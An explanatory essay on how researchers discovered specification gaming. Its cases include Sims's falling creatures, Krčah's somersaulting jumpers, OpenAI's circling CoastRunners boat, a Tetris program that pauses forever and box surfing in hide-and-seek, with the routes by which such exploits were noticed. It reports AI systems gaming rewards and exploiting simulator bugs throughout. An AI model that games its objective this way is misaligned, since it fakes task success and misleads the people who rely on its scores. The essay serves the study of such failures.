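# How specification gaming was discovered in classical reinforcement learning and artificial evolution

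## What it means to discover an exploit

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a blog post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, compares it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework and learns nothing. An exploit is the loophole or bug that lets a system raise its score without doing the intended task. Between the 1980s and about 2020, researchers who trained game-playing programs, or who used artificial evolution to design simulated robots, software and electronic circuits, repeatedly ran into exploits.

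An exploit looks like success at first, because everyone was hoping for a high score. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong and then find out what. Judging how much the noticing depended on a failure that anyone could see requires looking at particular experiments. Understanding those experiments takes some background in how the systems improve and what their developers can observe.

### Improving against a score

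Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated room. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. The formula that produces this number is the reward function. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the field's key concepts, gives the name "policy" to the agent's rule for choosing actions, and "return" to the total reward over a run. In the simplest case the return is a plain sum:

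R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Training usually starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent makes many runs, the learning algorithm makes actions that led to a high return more likely, and the cycle repeats. The designer's intention affects training only through the reward function and the environment, which the designer sets up beforehand. After that, only the return determines which actions become more likely.

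An evolutionary algorithm reaches a similar result by breeding candidate solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) breaks the process into copying, variation and selection. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, each stored as a data structure that serves as its genome. A fitness function, the counterpart of the reward function, scores every candidate. High scorers leave more copies, with small random changes, and the algorithm then scores the new generation. For a legged robot, an intuitive fitness function is the distance the robot walks before it falls.

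Some evolutionary experiments have no explicit fitness function. Their "organisms" are small self-copying programs that compete for processor time or memory, and the faster copiers come to fill the population. In these experiments, whatever rule the experimenter imposes on which organisms survive takes the place of a stated objective.

Reinforcement learning and artificial evolution both reward a candidate that scores well by accident as much as one that scores well by doing the task. Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than performing the real task. A search that tries thousands of variants will tend to find the simpler solution first.

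Most of this searching happens in a simulator, a program that computes how a world responds to what the agent or robot does. Physics simulators often run much faster than real time, which makes long experiments feasible, but they rarely match the physical world exactly. The reality gap is the difference between the two that makes a solution work in one and fail in the other. A rollout (also called an "episode" or "trajectory" in reinforcement learning) is one complete run of a trained or evolved system in its environment. Researchers can record a rollout and replay it later.

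### What the researcher sees

Few researchers watch all of training. They normally look at a score curve, which plots average reward or best fitness against training time. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, a guide for newcomers to the field, Achiam (2018) says he likes to look at the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of the total reward, the length of episodes, the agent's own estimates of future reward, and a few quantities internal to the algorithm. He also recommends watching videos, but only "every now and then".

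The Farama Foundation's *Recording Agents*, part of the documentation for the widely used reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, advises keeping statistics for every training episode but filming only some, because filming them all is impractical. Its worked example films every 250th of 10,000 episodes, which makes 40 videos. If the user sets no schedule, the library's published code films episodes whose numbers are perfect cubes (0, 1, 8, 27 and so on) up to episode 1,000, then every 1,000th episode, which makes 19 videos over the same run. Gymnasium is newer than the experiments of 1980 to 2020, so its defaults are only a rough guide to what earlier researchers watched. The documentation also says that a ten-second video sometimes reveals problems that hours of studying reward plots miss.

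Researchers pay the least attention to a system's internals. A neural network may consist of millions of numerical weights, and reading them explains very little. Evolved programs can be read as text, but Lehman and colleagues describe how they tend to fill up with junk code that a researcher could delete without changing what the program does.

Achiam warns that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently", meaning that the program runs without errors but the agent never learns the task. The flat score curve is at least a hint that something is wrong, but an exploit removes that hint because it makes the score rise.

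### A bad objective or a bug

Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes partly by cause. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases in which the formula measured something other than what the experimenter intended, and "unintended debugging" covers cases in which the system exploited an unknown fault in the software or hardware. As a rough test, the objective was badly chosen if the exploit would survive even when every line of code did exactly what its programmer meant. If correcting a line in the simulator or in the scorer (the code that computes the score) would remove the exploit, the cause was a bug.

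Objectives go wrong in ordinary ways. A designer may leave out a condition that seemed too obvious to write down. A designer may also add small rewards for intermediate steps, called shaping rewards, to make a hard task easier to learn, and these can change which behaviour gets the most reward.

Krakovna and colleagues caution against distinguishing too sharply between bad objectives and simulator bugs. They argue that a simulator bug is also a misspecification, since the designer assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the simulated physics was sound. The designers of a real traffic system could just as wrongly assume that its routing software has no security holes, which is a good reason not to dismiss simulator bugs as a laboratory curiosity. The distinction is still useful for the history of discovery because the two causes produce different evidence. A simulated body that exploits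 a bad objective obeys the simulator's physics and may just look silly, while one that exploits a physics bug may do something no real body could do, such as gaining speed from nowhere. The person looking for the cause also finds it in different places, in the formula for the objective or in the simulator's code.

Whether an exploit matters to researchers depends on the purpose of their work. Krakovna and colleagues write that if a game serves only as a benchmark for learning algorithms, a loophole is unimportant, and it is even a good sign that the agent found it. A researcher trying to beat a benchmark therefore has less reason to examine how the agent scored its points.

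### First sign and diagnosis

"Discovery" covers two events, which can be far apart. The first sign is the observation that made someone suspect a result was not what it seemed. The diagnosis is the check that established what the system was actually doing.

Suppose a team wants a simulated two-legged robot to walk. A rollout lasts ten seconds but ends early if the robot's torso touches the ground. The score is the average forward speed of the robot's centre of mass over the rollout. After a day of training, the robot walks 8 metres in ten seconds and scores 0.8 metres per second. Overnight, the score rises to 1.25. Judging by the score alone, the robot now walks more than 50% faster.

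In the morning someone notices in another column of the log that the average rollout has dropped from 10 seconds to 0.8. This first sign has several possible explanations. The robot may be tripping after a fast start, the simulator may be crashing, or a foot may be catching in the floor and causing a physics error that flings the robot forward. At 1.25 metres per second, the robot travels 1 metre in 0.8 seconds, which equals the height of its centre of mass. That is consistent with a plain fall, but it doesn't rule out the physics error.

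So the team plays back a rollout. The robot kicks off, goes stiff and falls on its face, which ends the rollout before its average speed can drop. To check this, the team rescores the old rollouts as distance covered divided by the full ten seconds. The walker still scores 0.8, but the faller drops to 0.1. Together, the replay and the rescoring show that the simulator worked properly, and that falling scored higher than walking because the score was average speed and the rollout stopped at the fall.

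If someone had watched the replay first, one clip would have provided both the first sign of the exploit and most of the diagnosis within seconds. Without such a clip, a researcher can know that something is wrong well before knowing what it is.

The toppling robot is also an example of "reward hacking", which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that, when all policies are allowed, including ones that act at random, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Nearly every imperfect score therefore has a loophole in principle, though the proof does not show whether training will find it. The definition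 requires a numerical true reward. In most of the older experiments the true objective existed only in the researcher's head, so the looser term "specification gaming" suits them better.

A first sign can also be a false alarm. Lehman and colleagues devote a category to surprising results that turned out to be legitimate, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome novelty from unwelcome novelty. Diagnosis establishes what the system did, but calling it an exploit also requires a judgement about what the designer wanted. Krakovna's earlier post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), reserved the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By that standard, a robot that scores by falling over is gaming the specification, but one that limps is just walking poorly.

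Published accounts often explain an exploit without saying what first alerted the researchers to it. A corrected reward function can show a later reader what was wrong, but not how anyone noticed. Lehman and colleagues, who chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, say such episodes are seldom published because many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a paper, because the episode usually had little to do with the research question, and because authors by convention report the final successful experiments as if they had run no others.

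### Routes to discovery

In the recorded cases exploits came to light by five routes, and any of them can supply the first sign, the diagnosis or both.

Watching replays is the most familiar way to discover an exploit. It requires a visual rendering of the behaviour and someone willing to watch it. Lehman and colleagues urge practitioners to do this regularly with anything produced in a simulator.

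An implausible score is an easier warning sign to notice, because the researcher already has the number. The score may be nearly perfect almost immediately on a problem the researcher thought was hard, or a quantity may rise when the experiment should have held it constant. Researchers can recognize such a sign only if they have a firm expectation of what is plausible, and the score doesn't show how the exploit works.

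Inspecting the evolved object means reading the program, tracing which sensors a network uses, or measuring the parts of a design. A missing part can also reveal an exploit. For example, a controller with no connection to the sensor its task requires cannot be doing the task as intended, however well it scores.

When a solution fails on other hardware, the failure is weak evidence of an exploit until someone finds the cause. A controller that made a robot walk in simulation may make the real robot fall, or a circuit that worked on one chip may not work on another of the same model. The failure shows that the solution depended on something in its original setting. This could be a bug, or an ordinary reality gap, such as a floor with slightly more friction than the simulator assumed.

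A later independent test scores the finished system on inputs or by a measure not used in its training. It can expose an exploit even when the solution scored well on every earlier measure. But someone has to run the test, and that may happen long after the original result.

### How much there is to see

Exploits also differ in how visible they are. An exploit is visually obvious if an untrained person watching one ordinary replay would see that the system had not done the task. The toppling robot is an example.

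Other exploits are visible only with the right viewpoint, expertise or instrument. Suppose the robot stays upright and walks, but a bug makes its joints three times as strong as any real motor. An ordinary replay would show a robot walking briskly and well. An engineer might become suspicious, and a plot of the forces at the joints would show that they were too strong.

The remaining exploits cannot be spotted by watching for odd movements, because they occur in systems without bodies, such as an evolved program that prints numbers or a circuit that puts out a steady voltage.

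These grades describe the exploit, while the routes describe what people did to find it, and the two need not match. In the invented example, a child could have spotted the failure on video, but the first sign of it came from a column of numbers because nobody had played the video. Grading also happens in hindsight. Lehman and colleagues caution that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. Similarly, a viewer who already knows the trick will surely see it at once in a replay, so a fair test needs a viewer who knows what the task was but has no idea that anything went wrong.

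## Simulated creatures that fell, twitched and walked on their elbows

The toppling robot is a made-up example, but it closely resembles some of the creatures that Karl Sims evolved at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Sims's four-minute video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows the successful creatures, which are made of blocks and swim, walk, jump, follow a light and compete for a green cube in a simulated world.

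Sims evolved bodies and controllers together. Each creature was a set of rigid blocks connected by joints, and its controller was a network of simple computing elements that took joint angles and points of contact as input and applied forces at the joints. A typical population held 300 creatures. Sims scored each one in a trial of about ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth as parents, and repeated this for 50 to 100 generations. At the end of a run he inspected the most successful creatures. He wrote that watching every trial would take too much patience. At ten seconds per trial, 300 creatures over 100 generations could add up to more than 80 hours of movement.

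### Falling instead of walking

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's fitness function for the walkers was a creature's average ground velocity over its ten seconds of life, and he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

Tall creatures could score well by falling over. When a uniform pole tips over without slipping, its centre of mass moves horizontally by half the pole's length. In a hypothetical ten-second trial, a 5-metre pole would move its centre of mass 2.5 metres, an average of 0.25 metres per second. A crawler would have to keep moving for the whole trial to match that, and a taller pole would still beat it. Height was also easy to evolve. Sims's genomes stored the dimensions of each block as numbers, so a single mutation could make a body taller,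 while a walking gait needs several joints to move in the right order.

To keep creatures from scoring well by falling over, Sims ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then measured their speed. He let the bodies settle in the same way before the contests for the cube. He also started each creature behind a slanting plane, so that taller ones began further back. He called falling onto the cube an "inelegant strategy", though some of the contestants he described still reached it by falling forward with an arm out.

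Neither of Sims's two 1994 technical papers on the creatures explains how he found out about the falling. He wrote only that it "can be necessary" to stop creatures from gaining speed this way, then described the remedy. His web page for the video mentions a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating. So he had footage of some exploits, but it could have been recorded after he already knew about them. He habitually inspected the winners, so he would have seen a falling creature sooner or later, but he may have noticed a strange body height or speed in the numbers before that, and nothing he published settles which happened first.

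Anyone who knew that the creature was supposed to walk would see from a picture that it fell over instead. The physics was sound, so a viewer who also knew the fitness function would understand the high score without any further check.

### Jumping without leaving the ground

The experiments of Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, are much better documented. He built on Sims's work with a different simulator. He wanted to evolve creatures that jump as high as possible, and Lehman and colleagues describe two fitness functions he tried.

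The first function was the maximum elevation of the creature's centre of gravity during the test:

F₁ = the highest value of z_cg(t) during the test

where z_cg(t) is the height of the centre of gravity at time t. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it also produced tall, static towers, which scored well without moving at all. It doesn't take much of a tower. If weight is spread evenly through the body, the centre of gravity of a 15-centimetre creature sits at 7.5 centimetres, and a 7-centimetre jump lifts it to 14.5. A tower 30 centimetres tall scores 15 by standing still. Lehman and colleagues do not say how Krčah noticed the towers.

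To close the loophole, he switched to measuring a block at the bottom of the body:

F₂ = the highest value of z_k(t) during the test

where k is the block closest to the ground at the start. A static tower now scores almost nothing, because its lowest block stays where it is.

When Krčah looked at the quantitative output of the new experiments, he was surprised to find that some of the evolved creatures were extremely tall and had improved their jumps nearly tenfold. If the baseline is the 7 centimetres of the first experiments, they were apparently jumping about 70 centimetres. The results were odd but were not proof of an error, since the new fitness function might have produced much better jumpers.

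When he watched the creatures, he saw that each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and began to fall head first. As it turned over, the foot swung up into the air. Because the foot was the block that had started closest to the ground, F₂ recorded a huge jump. A longer pole let the foot go higher, which explains why the best jumpers were so tall.

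Sims had also scored jumping by the height of the lowest part, in wording close to Krčah's. If "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, an upside-down pole scores almost nothing, because its head is now near the ground. Krčah had instead chosen one block at the start and tracked it throughout.

In this case a number clearly gave the first sign of the exploit, and the replay then showed what it was. The replay alone would have been enough for both, since a pole tipping over does not look like a jump, but somebody needed a reason to play it. The experiments in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008), a set of conference slides, show how easily nobody might have had one. Jumping was one of four tasks, each with a winning fitness value fixed in advance. Krčah ran each configuration 30 times and compared algorithms by how many fitness evaluations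 they needed to produce a winner. Under this design, a somersaulting pole that passes the winning value counts as a success, and the comparison can be completed without a single replay. The slides mention neither towers nor somersaults, so they do not show whether the exploits arose in these experiments or in separate ones.

The story has also been distorted in retelling. On the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2018), the host described a creature that was supposed to learn to somersault but grew tall and fell over, mistaking the cheat for the task. In the same interview Jeff Clune, who co-led the anecdote collection, said that researchers used to trade these stories over beers without fact-checking, and that details could grow like the size of a fish. He and his colleagues therefore asked the people involved to send in their own accounts, and made them co-authors. These co-authors include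 Sims, Krčah and at least one of the original researchers for every other case in this section. The accounts are first-hand, but they were written long after the events, more than twenty years later in Sims's case.

### Energy out of nowhere

Other creatures of Sims's exploited faults in the simulator.

He evolved swimmers in simulated water, which meant switching off gravity and adding resistance to movement. They too scored by speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at first used a simple Euler method to calculate motion. A method of this kind advances time in small steps of length Δt. In its simplest form, it assumes that velocity and acceleration do not change during a step:

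new position = position + velocity × Δt

new velocity = velocity + acceleration × Δt

The assumption is always slightly wrong for a part that swings back and forth. The force pulling the part back should grow as it moves outwards, but the calculation uses the weaker force from the start of the step. The part therefore travels a little too far and comes back a little too fast.

The error is easy to work out for a weight on a frictionless spring. Let ω be 2π times the number of swings per second. The energy of the weight is proportional to v² + ω²x², where x is its position and v its velocity, and its acceleration is −ω²x. Putting the two update rules into that expression shows that each step multiplies the energy by

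1 + (ωΔt)²

This factor is always greater than one, so the weight gains energy at every step, although a real spring would gain none. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy each second, which could easily go unnoticed. At ten swings per second, its energy grows about fiftyfold each second.

The same kind of error rewarded fast movement in Sims's creatures, although the figures would have been different because the creatures had muscles and met resistance from the water. Some evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the energy gained from the error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Small parts were probably well suited to this. In Sims's simulator, a joint's strength grew with the cross-sectional area of the parts it connected, while their mass grew with volume, so smaller parts could accelerate faster.

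The jumpers exploited a different fault, in the collision code. When they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the resulting error threw them into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers", as Lehman and colleagues put it.

Sims's technical papers mention neither the twitching swimmers nor the grasshoppers. The simulator he described there used a more accurate integration method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary, but he did not say that it had replaced an earlier one. He gave only a general warning that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, even round-off errors. He called this a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a simulator. "Amusing" suggests that he had watched some of the results, but this is weak evidence, and Lehman and colleagues do not say what the first sign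 of the problem was either.

Watching the creatures would have revealed less here than it did with the ones that fell. The swimmer does cross the water and the jumper does leave the ground, so an untrained viewer might conclude that both had done the task, if in a peculiar way. Someone with a firm idea of how fast a block creature ought to swim would become suspicious, but no replay shows an integration error. One way to test for it would be to run the same creature again with a shorter time step. In the spring example, halving the step halves the rate at which the energy grows, whereas the speed of a swimmer that doesn't exploit the error should barely change.

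Nearly two decades later, the time step caused trouble again in experiments by Nick Cheney and colleagues (2013), who evolved the shapes of soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short a time step each robot needed. It treated robots with fewer cells as more stable and gave them longer steps.

As Lehman and colleagues describe it, the robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such a long time step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and applied an upward force to push them out. Real ground resists a foot on the way in, so the foot gets back no more energy than it put in. The simulated ground didn't resist the cells as they sank, so they gained energy from each push. The robots vibrated, and the repeated pushes moved them quickly across the floor.

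A longer time step lets a cell sink deeper into the ground before the simulator pushes it back. A cell moving downwards at 1 metre per second sinks at most a tenth of a millimetre in a step of one ten-thousandth of a second, but up to a centimetre in a step of one hundredth. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a cell that sinks a hundred times deeper gets back ten thousand times the energy. Sims's swimmers had moved further in each step by twitching faster, while Cheney's robots made the steps longer by evolving smaller bodies.

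The team patched the simulator by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot, and changing the time step calculation to reduce ground penetration. The cause is clear from these changes, but Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the team first noticed the problem from a suspicious speed, an unusually small body or a video.

A video shows a small blob shivering across the floor. An engineer would probably ask where the energy came from, but a layperson might accept the movement, since some vibrating toys move like this. Viewers can't see the link between the number of cells and the length of the time step. To find it, someone had to know how the simulator chose its steps.

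### A slow arm and an impossible gait

David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen (1996) evolved neural networks to control OSCAR-6, a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target point in mid-air. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution took five times as long after Moriarty and Miikkulainen modified the simulator, whereas an exploit usually makes the score rise faster than expected.

A bug introduced with the change of simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards a target far from its starting position. The researchers watched the evolved controller slowly turn the elbow away from the target and then whip it back, swinging the entire robot round by inertia. The controller repeated this until the arm reached the target. This presumably worked because friction can hold a base still against a slow, gentle push but not against a sharp one.

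Here too, the first sign of a problem was a number, although it measured how long evolution took rather than the score. It was informative only because the researchers had earlier runs for comparison. The replay alone showed an arm reaching its target by a strange route, which is not an obvious failure, though someone who knew the robot would have wondered why it didn't just turn.

Lehman and colleagues classify the case as unintended debugging, and it did uncover a bug. The behaviour is hard to call specification gaming, though, because the controller got the arm to the target, as the researchers wanted, even though the bug made the task harder.

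How to classify the work of Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) also depends on what the researchers wanted. They wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. Before any damage occurred, they used evolution in a simulator to build a large repertoire of gaits. The damaged robot could then try promising ones until it found one that still worked.

To get a varied set of gaits, the team used MAP-Elites. This algorithm divides candidates into categories and looks for the best one in each, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm looks for the best overall. The team categorized gaits by the fraction of time each of the robot's six feet touched the ground. For example, one category might hold gaits in which the robot walks on five feet and the sixth never touches the ground. The algorithm kept the fastest gait it found in each category.

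One category required all six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it. Lehman and colleagues report that the puzzled researchers then watched the video, which showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The team first noticed a table entry that should have been blank, and the picture explained it within seconds. The picture alone would have been enough if anyone had happened to choose it, but the team knew which one to choose because of the table. Even with only five levels of contact for each of the six feet, there would have been 5⁶, or 15,625, categories to choose from.

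As in Krčah's result, a body turned upside down and scored where its designer thought no score was possible. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless class the elbow gait as an unexpected but valid solution, which fits the purpose of the experiment. Krčah wanted jumping and his pole did not jump, whereas Cully's team wanted as many different ways of walking as possible and used the foot-contact numbers to encourage variety. Walking on elbows is a different way of walking, and a robot with damaged feet might well need it.

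One possible objection is that Lehman and colleagues also describe the 0% category as walking without using any legs, and elbows are parts of legs. Read that way, foot contact was an imperfect measure of leg use, and the robot scored 0% while still using its legs. That would matter to someone who needed a robot that could move with its legs torn off, but the team wanted variety. Another possible objection is that the feet may touch the ground while the robot is turning over. Those contacts did not count because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run. The researchers deliberately excluded that period to judge the settled gait without the influence of the starting position, and in the settled gait the feet do stay in the air.

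Neither objection makes the gait an exploit. It might still fail on the physical robot, as other controllers that worked in simulation have failed on real machines.

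## The racing boat that circled, and other agents watched at play

Most people know how a race should end, even if they have never played the game. Someone watching a simulated boat race therefore has a clearer idea of what should happen than someone watching a six-legged robot try out new ways to walk.

In 2016, researchers at the AI laboratory OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. They used Universe, the laboratory's new software for training and measuring agents. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described the result that December in a blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat has since become one of the best-known examples of specification gaming.

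### The boat in the lagoon

Most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game awards no points for progress. The researchers assumed that high scores would go with finishing the race, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games.

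The trained agent instead steered into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

To take made-up numbers, suppose a boat that races well finishes in two minutes and hits 40 targets. If the three targets in the lagoon come back every 7.5 seconds, a boat that circles there for two minutes makes 16 circuits and hits 48 targets, which is 20% more. The score depends only on the number of hits, so hitting the same three targets repeatedly counts as much as hitting new ones further along the course.

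The agent did not need a bug to do this. OpenAI's account gives no sign that CoastRunners miscounted its targets, though an agent that later ran up points in the Atari game Q*bert did exploit a bug. The makers of CoastRunners had presumably relied on players wanting to win the race. Krakovna and colleagues treat the case as badly designed reward shaping, which describes the effect of the targets well, although the shaping was already part of the game. The mistake OpenAI's researchers made was to accept the game's score as a measure of racing.

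The researchers had little reason to doubt a score 20% above the human average. They wanted agents that played well, and by 2016 agents had already beaten human scores in many Atari games. The nearly tenfold improvement in the jumps of Krčah's creatures was odd in itself, but a 20% margin was believable. People who race properly also hit targets on the way, so the boat could simply have been racing well and missing fewer of them.

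The score would have been even more misleading for comparing learning systems. OpenAI reported that the circling boat scored higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way. An agent that learned to race perfectly would therefore have ranked below the one in the lagoon, and a researcher choosing between the two algorithms by score would have picked the wrong one. Recording the share of races finished would have exposed the problem at once, but Clark and Amodei do not mention doing so.

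They also did not say in 2016 who had noticed the circling, or how. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a conference talk, Clark (2025) credited Amodei with finding the behaviour and recalled him saying "I love this boat", followed by "It explains the safety problem". Clark also mentioned the screen recording that went with the post. Brian Christian, who talked to Amodei for his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020), likewise describes him in the autumn of 2016 staring at the boat as it does doughnuts in a small harbour, hits a stone quay and catches fire.

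In both his post and his talk, Clark describes Amodei reacting to what the boat did on the screen, and he mentions no suspicious number. But he does not say what made Amodei look. Amodei may have been checking a score, or watching agents play may have been part of his job.

Clark also misremembered some details slightly. In the talk, the boat heads for the centre of the course and drives over a single high-score barrel, whereas the post describes three targets in an isolated lagoon. The post is the better source for what the boat did because it was written within months of the experiment, but the talk is more useful on who discovered the behaviour.

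The replay was a good way to catch this exploit, but viewers had to watch for long enough. A clip of a few seconds would show a boat turning and hitting a target, as any player might. Only on the second or third circuit would it become clear that the boat wasn't going anywhere. Viewers also had to know that this was a race, since someone who believed the aim was to hit as many targets as possible would have seen an expert at work. To explain the circling, rather than just notice it, they also had to know where the points came from.

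### A bicycle that went round and a game that stood still

An agent in Copenhagen had also ridden in circles nearly twenty years earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An untrained agent moving at random would almost never reach the goal, so they added a shaping reward for riding towards it. In their first attempts they did not penalise riding away from the goal, and the bicycle circled near its starting point. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the page for a podcast interview, list the bicycle among the episode's best stories and write that the agent discovers it can do better by riding in circles than by reaching its destination.

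A simplified version of the reward shows why. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle of radius r, with the goal far off, the bicycle gets about 2r metres closer during one half of the lap and moves the same distance away during the other. Each lap therefore earns about 2r points, or 60 points at a radius of 30 metres. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points plus any bonus for arriving, and then the ride ends. By the end of its 17th lap, the circling bicycle has collected 1,020 points, and it can keep going.

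If the agent also loses a point for every metre it moves away, a lap earns 2r − 2r = 0. This is a simple case of what Krakovna and colleagues call potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state the agent can be in. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for each step is then the change in potential:

F = Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before the step)

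(The full version also allows for discounting, which makes later rewards count for less.) Over a whole ride, these extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). A loop ends where it started, so its total is zero however often the agent repeats it. The targets in CoastRunners broke this rule, as the bicycle's reward did, because each circuit of the lagoon brought the boat back to the same place with three more targets hit.

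A bicycle moves over flat ground, so one plot of its whole path is enough to show that it is circling, without an animation. Randløv and Alstrøm may have noticed the problem this way, but Wiblin and Harris's summary explains only the behaviour, not how it was discovered. Because the bicycle had a definite goal, Randløv and Alstrøm could also have counted arrivals and seen the shaping reward rise while the number of successful rides stayed at zero.

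A viewer can learn less from watching another system, which paused a game of Tetris. Tom Murphy, an American programmer, wrote it in 2013 to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console from the 1980s. It used neither evolution nor reinforcement learning in the usual sense. One program searched a recording of a person playing for values in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score or the position in a level. A second program tried sequences of button presses in an emulator, software that imitates the console, and kept those that raised the values.

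In Tetris, pieces fall into a pile, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Murphy's program stacked its pieces badly and, just before it would have lost, paused the game permanently. The values it was using ranked losing below staying in the same position, and it could only stay there by pausing.

This exploit didn't produce an impressive score, because the score doesn't rise while the game is paused. Murphy's program produced recordings of button presses that the emulator could play back, so he presumably saw the pause on the screen. A frozen screen alone might just mean that the program had crashed, but anyone who has played Tetris can recognize the trick from the few seconds before it, when the pile is almost at the top. Pausing forever does prevent a loss, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the aim, and Murphy's was to get a computer to play the game.

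### Hide-and-seek

In these three cases the agent stopped making progress, which is fairly easy to recognize. The agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) kept getting better at their game, partly by exploiting faults in the simulated world.

The team, mostly at OpenAI, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders earned a point while all of them stayed out of sight and lost a point while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp, because the researchers wanted to see whether competition alone would lead them to use tools.

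The hide-and-seek agents developed their strategies in stages. At first, the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push a ramp up to a shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The team expected this to be the last stage.

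But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began "box surfing". A seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena to the hiders' shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts the figure at almost 390 million games, and reports that by 458 million the hiders had responded by locking all the boxes before building. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told the magazine.

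The simulated agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this whether or not they were touching the ground. A seeker on top of a box could therefore move it by gripping it and pushing itself forward. A person standing on a box can't drag it along by pulling at it, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards.

To follow the stages, Baker and colleagues plotted the furthest that any box or ramp moved in a game and how many the agents had locked by the end, with separate figures for the preparation phase. Fort building showed up clearly, because the hiders moved and locked far more boxes before the seekers were released. Box surfing produced only a slight increase in box movement during the rest of the game, which didn't reveal that agents were riding the boxes. The researchers warn that such measures are ambiguous, since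 the distance an object moves doesn't show which way it went.

The reward was also a poor guide to what the agents had learned. When both sides improve together, neither may gain much reward, so the curve can stay flat while they learn a lot. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all.

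So somebody almost certainly had to watch a game to recognize surfing. The paper illustrates every strategy with a row of snapshots from a single game, and OpenAI wrote in its blog post on the project that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies. Neither account establishes whether the first hint came from a plot or a video.

The games were easy to follow because they were short and children know the rules of hide-and-seek. The programmers had drawn the agents as little jelly monsters with big heads and bright eyes, partly to make them easier to observe, according to Quanta Magazine. But nobody could watch more than a tiny sample. At the team's reported training speed, more than 1,000 games finished every second, and watching all 380 million at ten seconds each would take 120 years. A small sample was enough to spot box surfing because all the agents shared one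 learned policy, so a trick that worked for one seeker soon appeared in many games.

Packt Hub, a technology site, reported OpenAI's list of other surprises from the project. Before the team added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would in rare cases grab a box and run away with it endlessly. Hiders also exploited the simulator's contact physics to get ramps out of the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Rare tricks are harder to catch. If a trick occurs in one game out of a hundred, someone who watches 40 games picked at random will miss it about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

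Baker and colleagues don't say when in training these other exploits appeared, or who spotted them. The published rules do include one remedy, a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Sims likewise documented a fix for creatures falling over, but left no record of the first sign of the problem.

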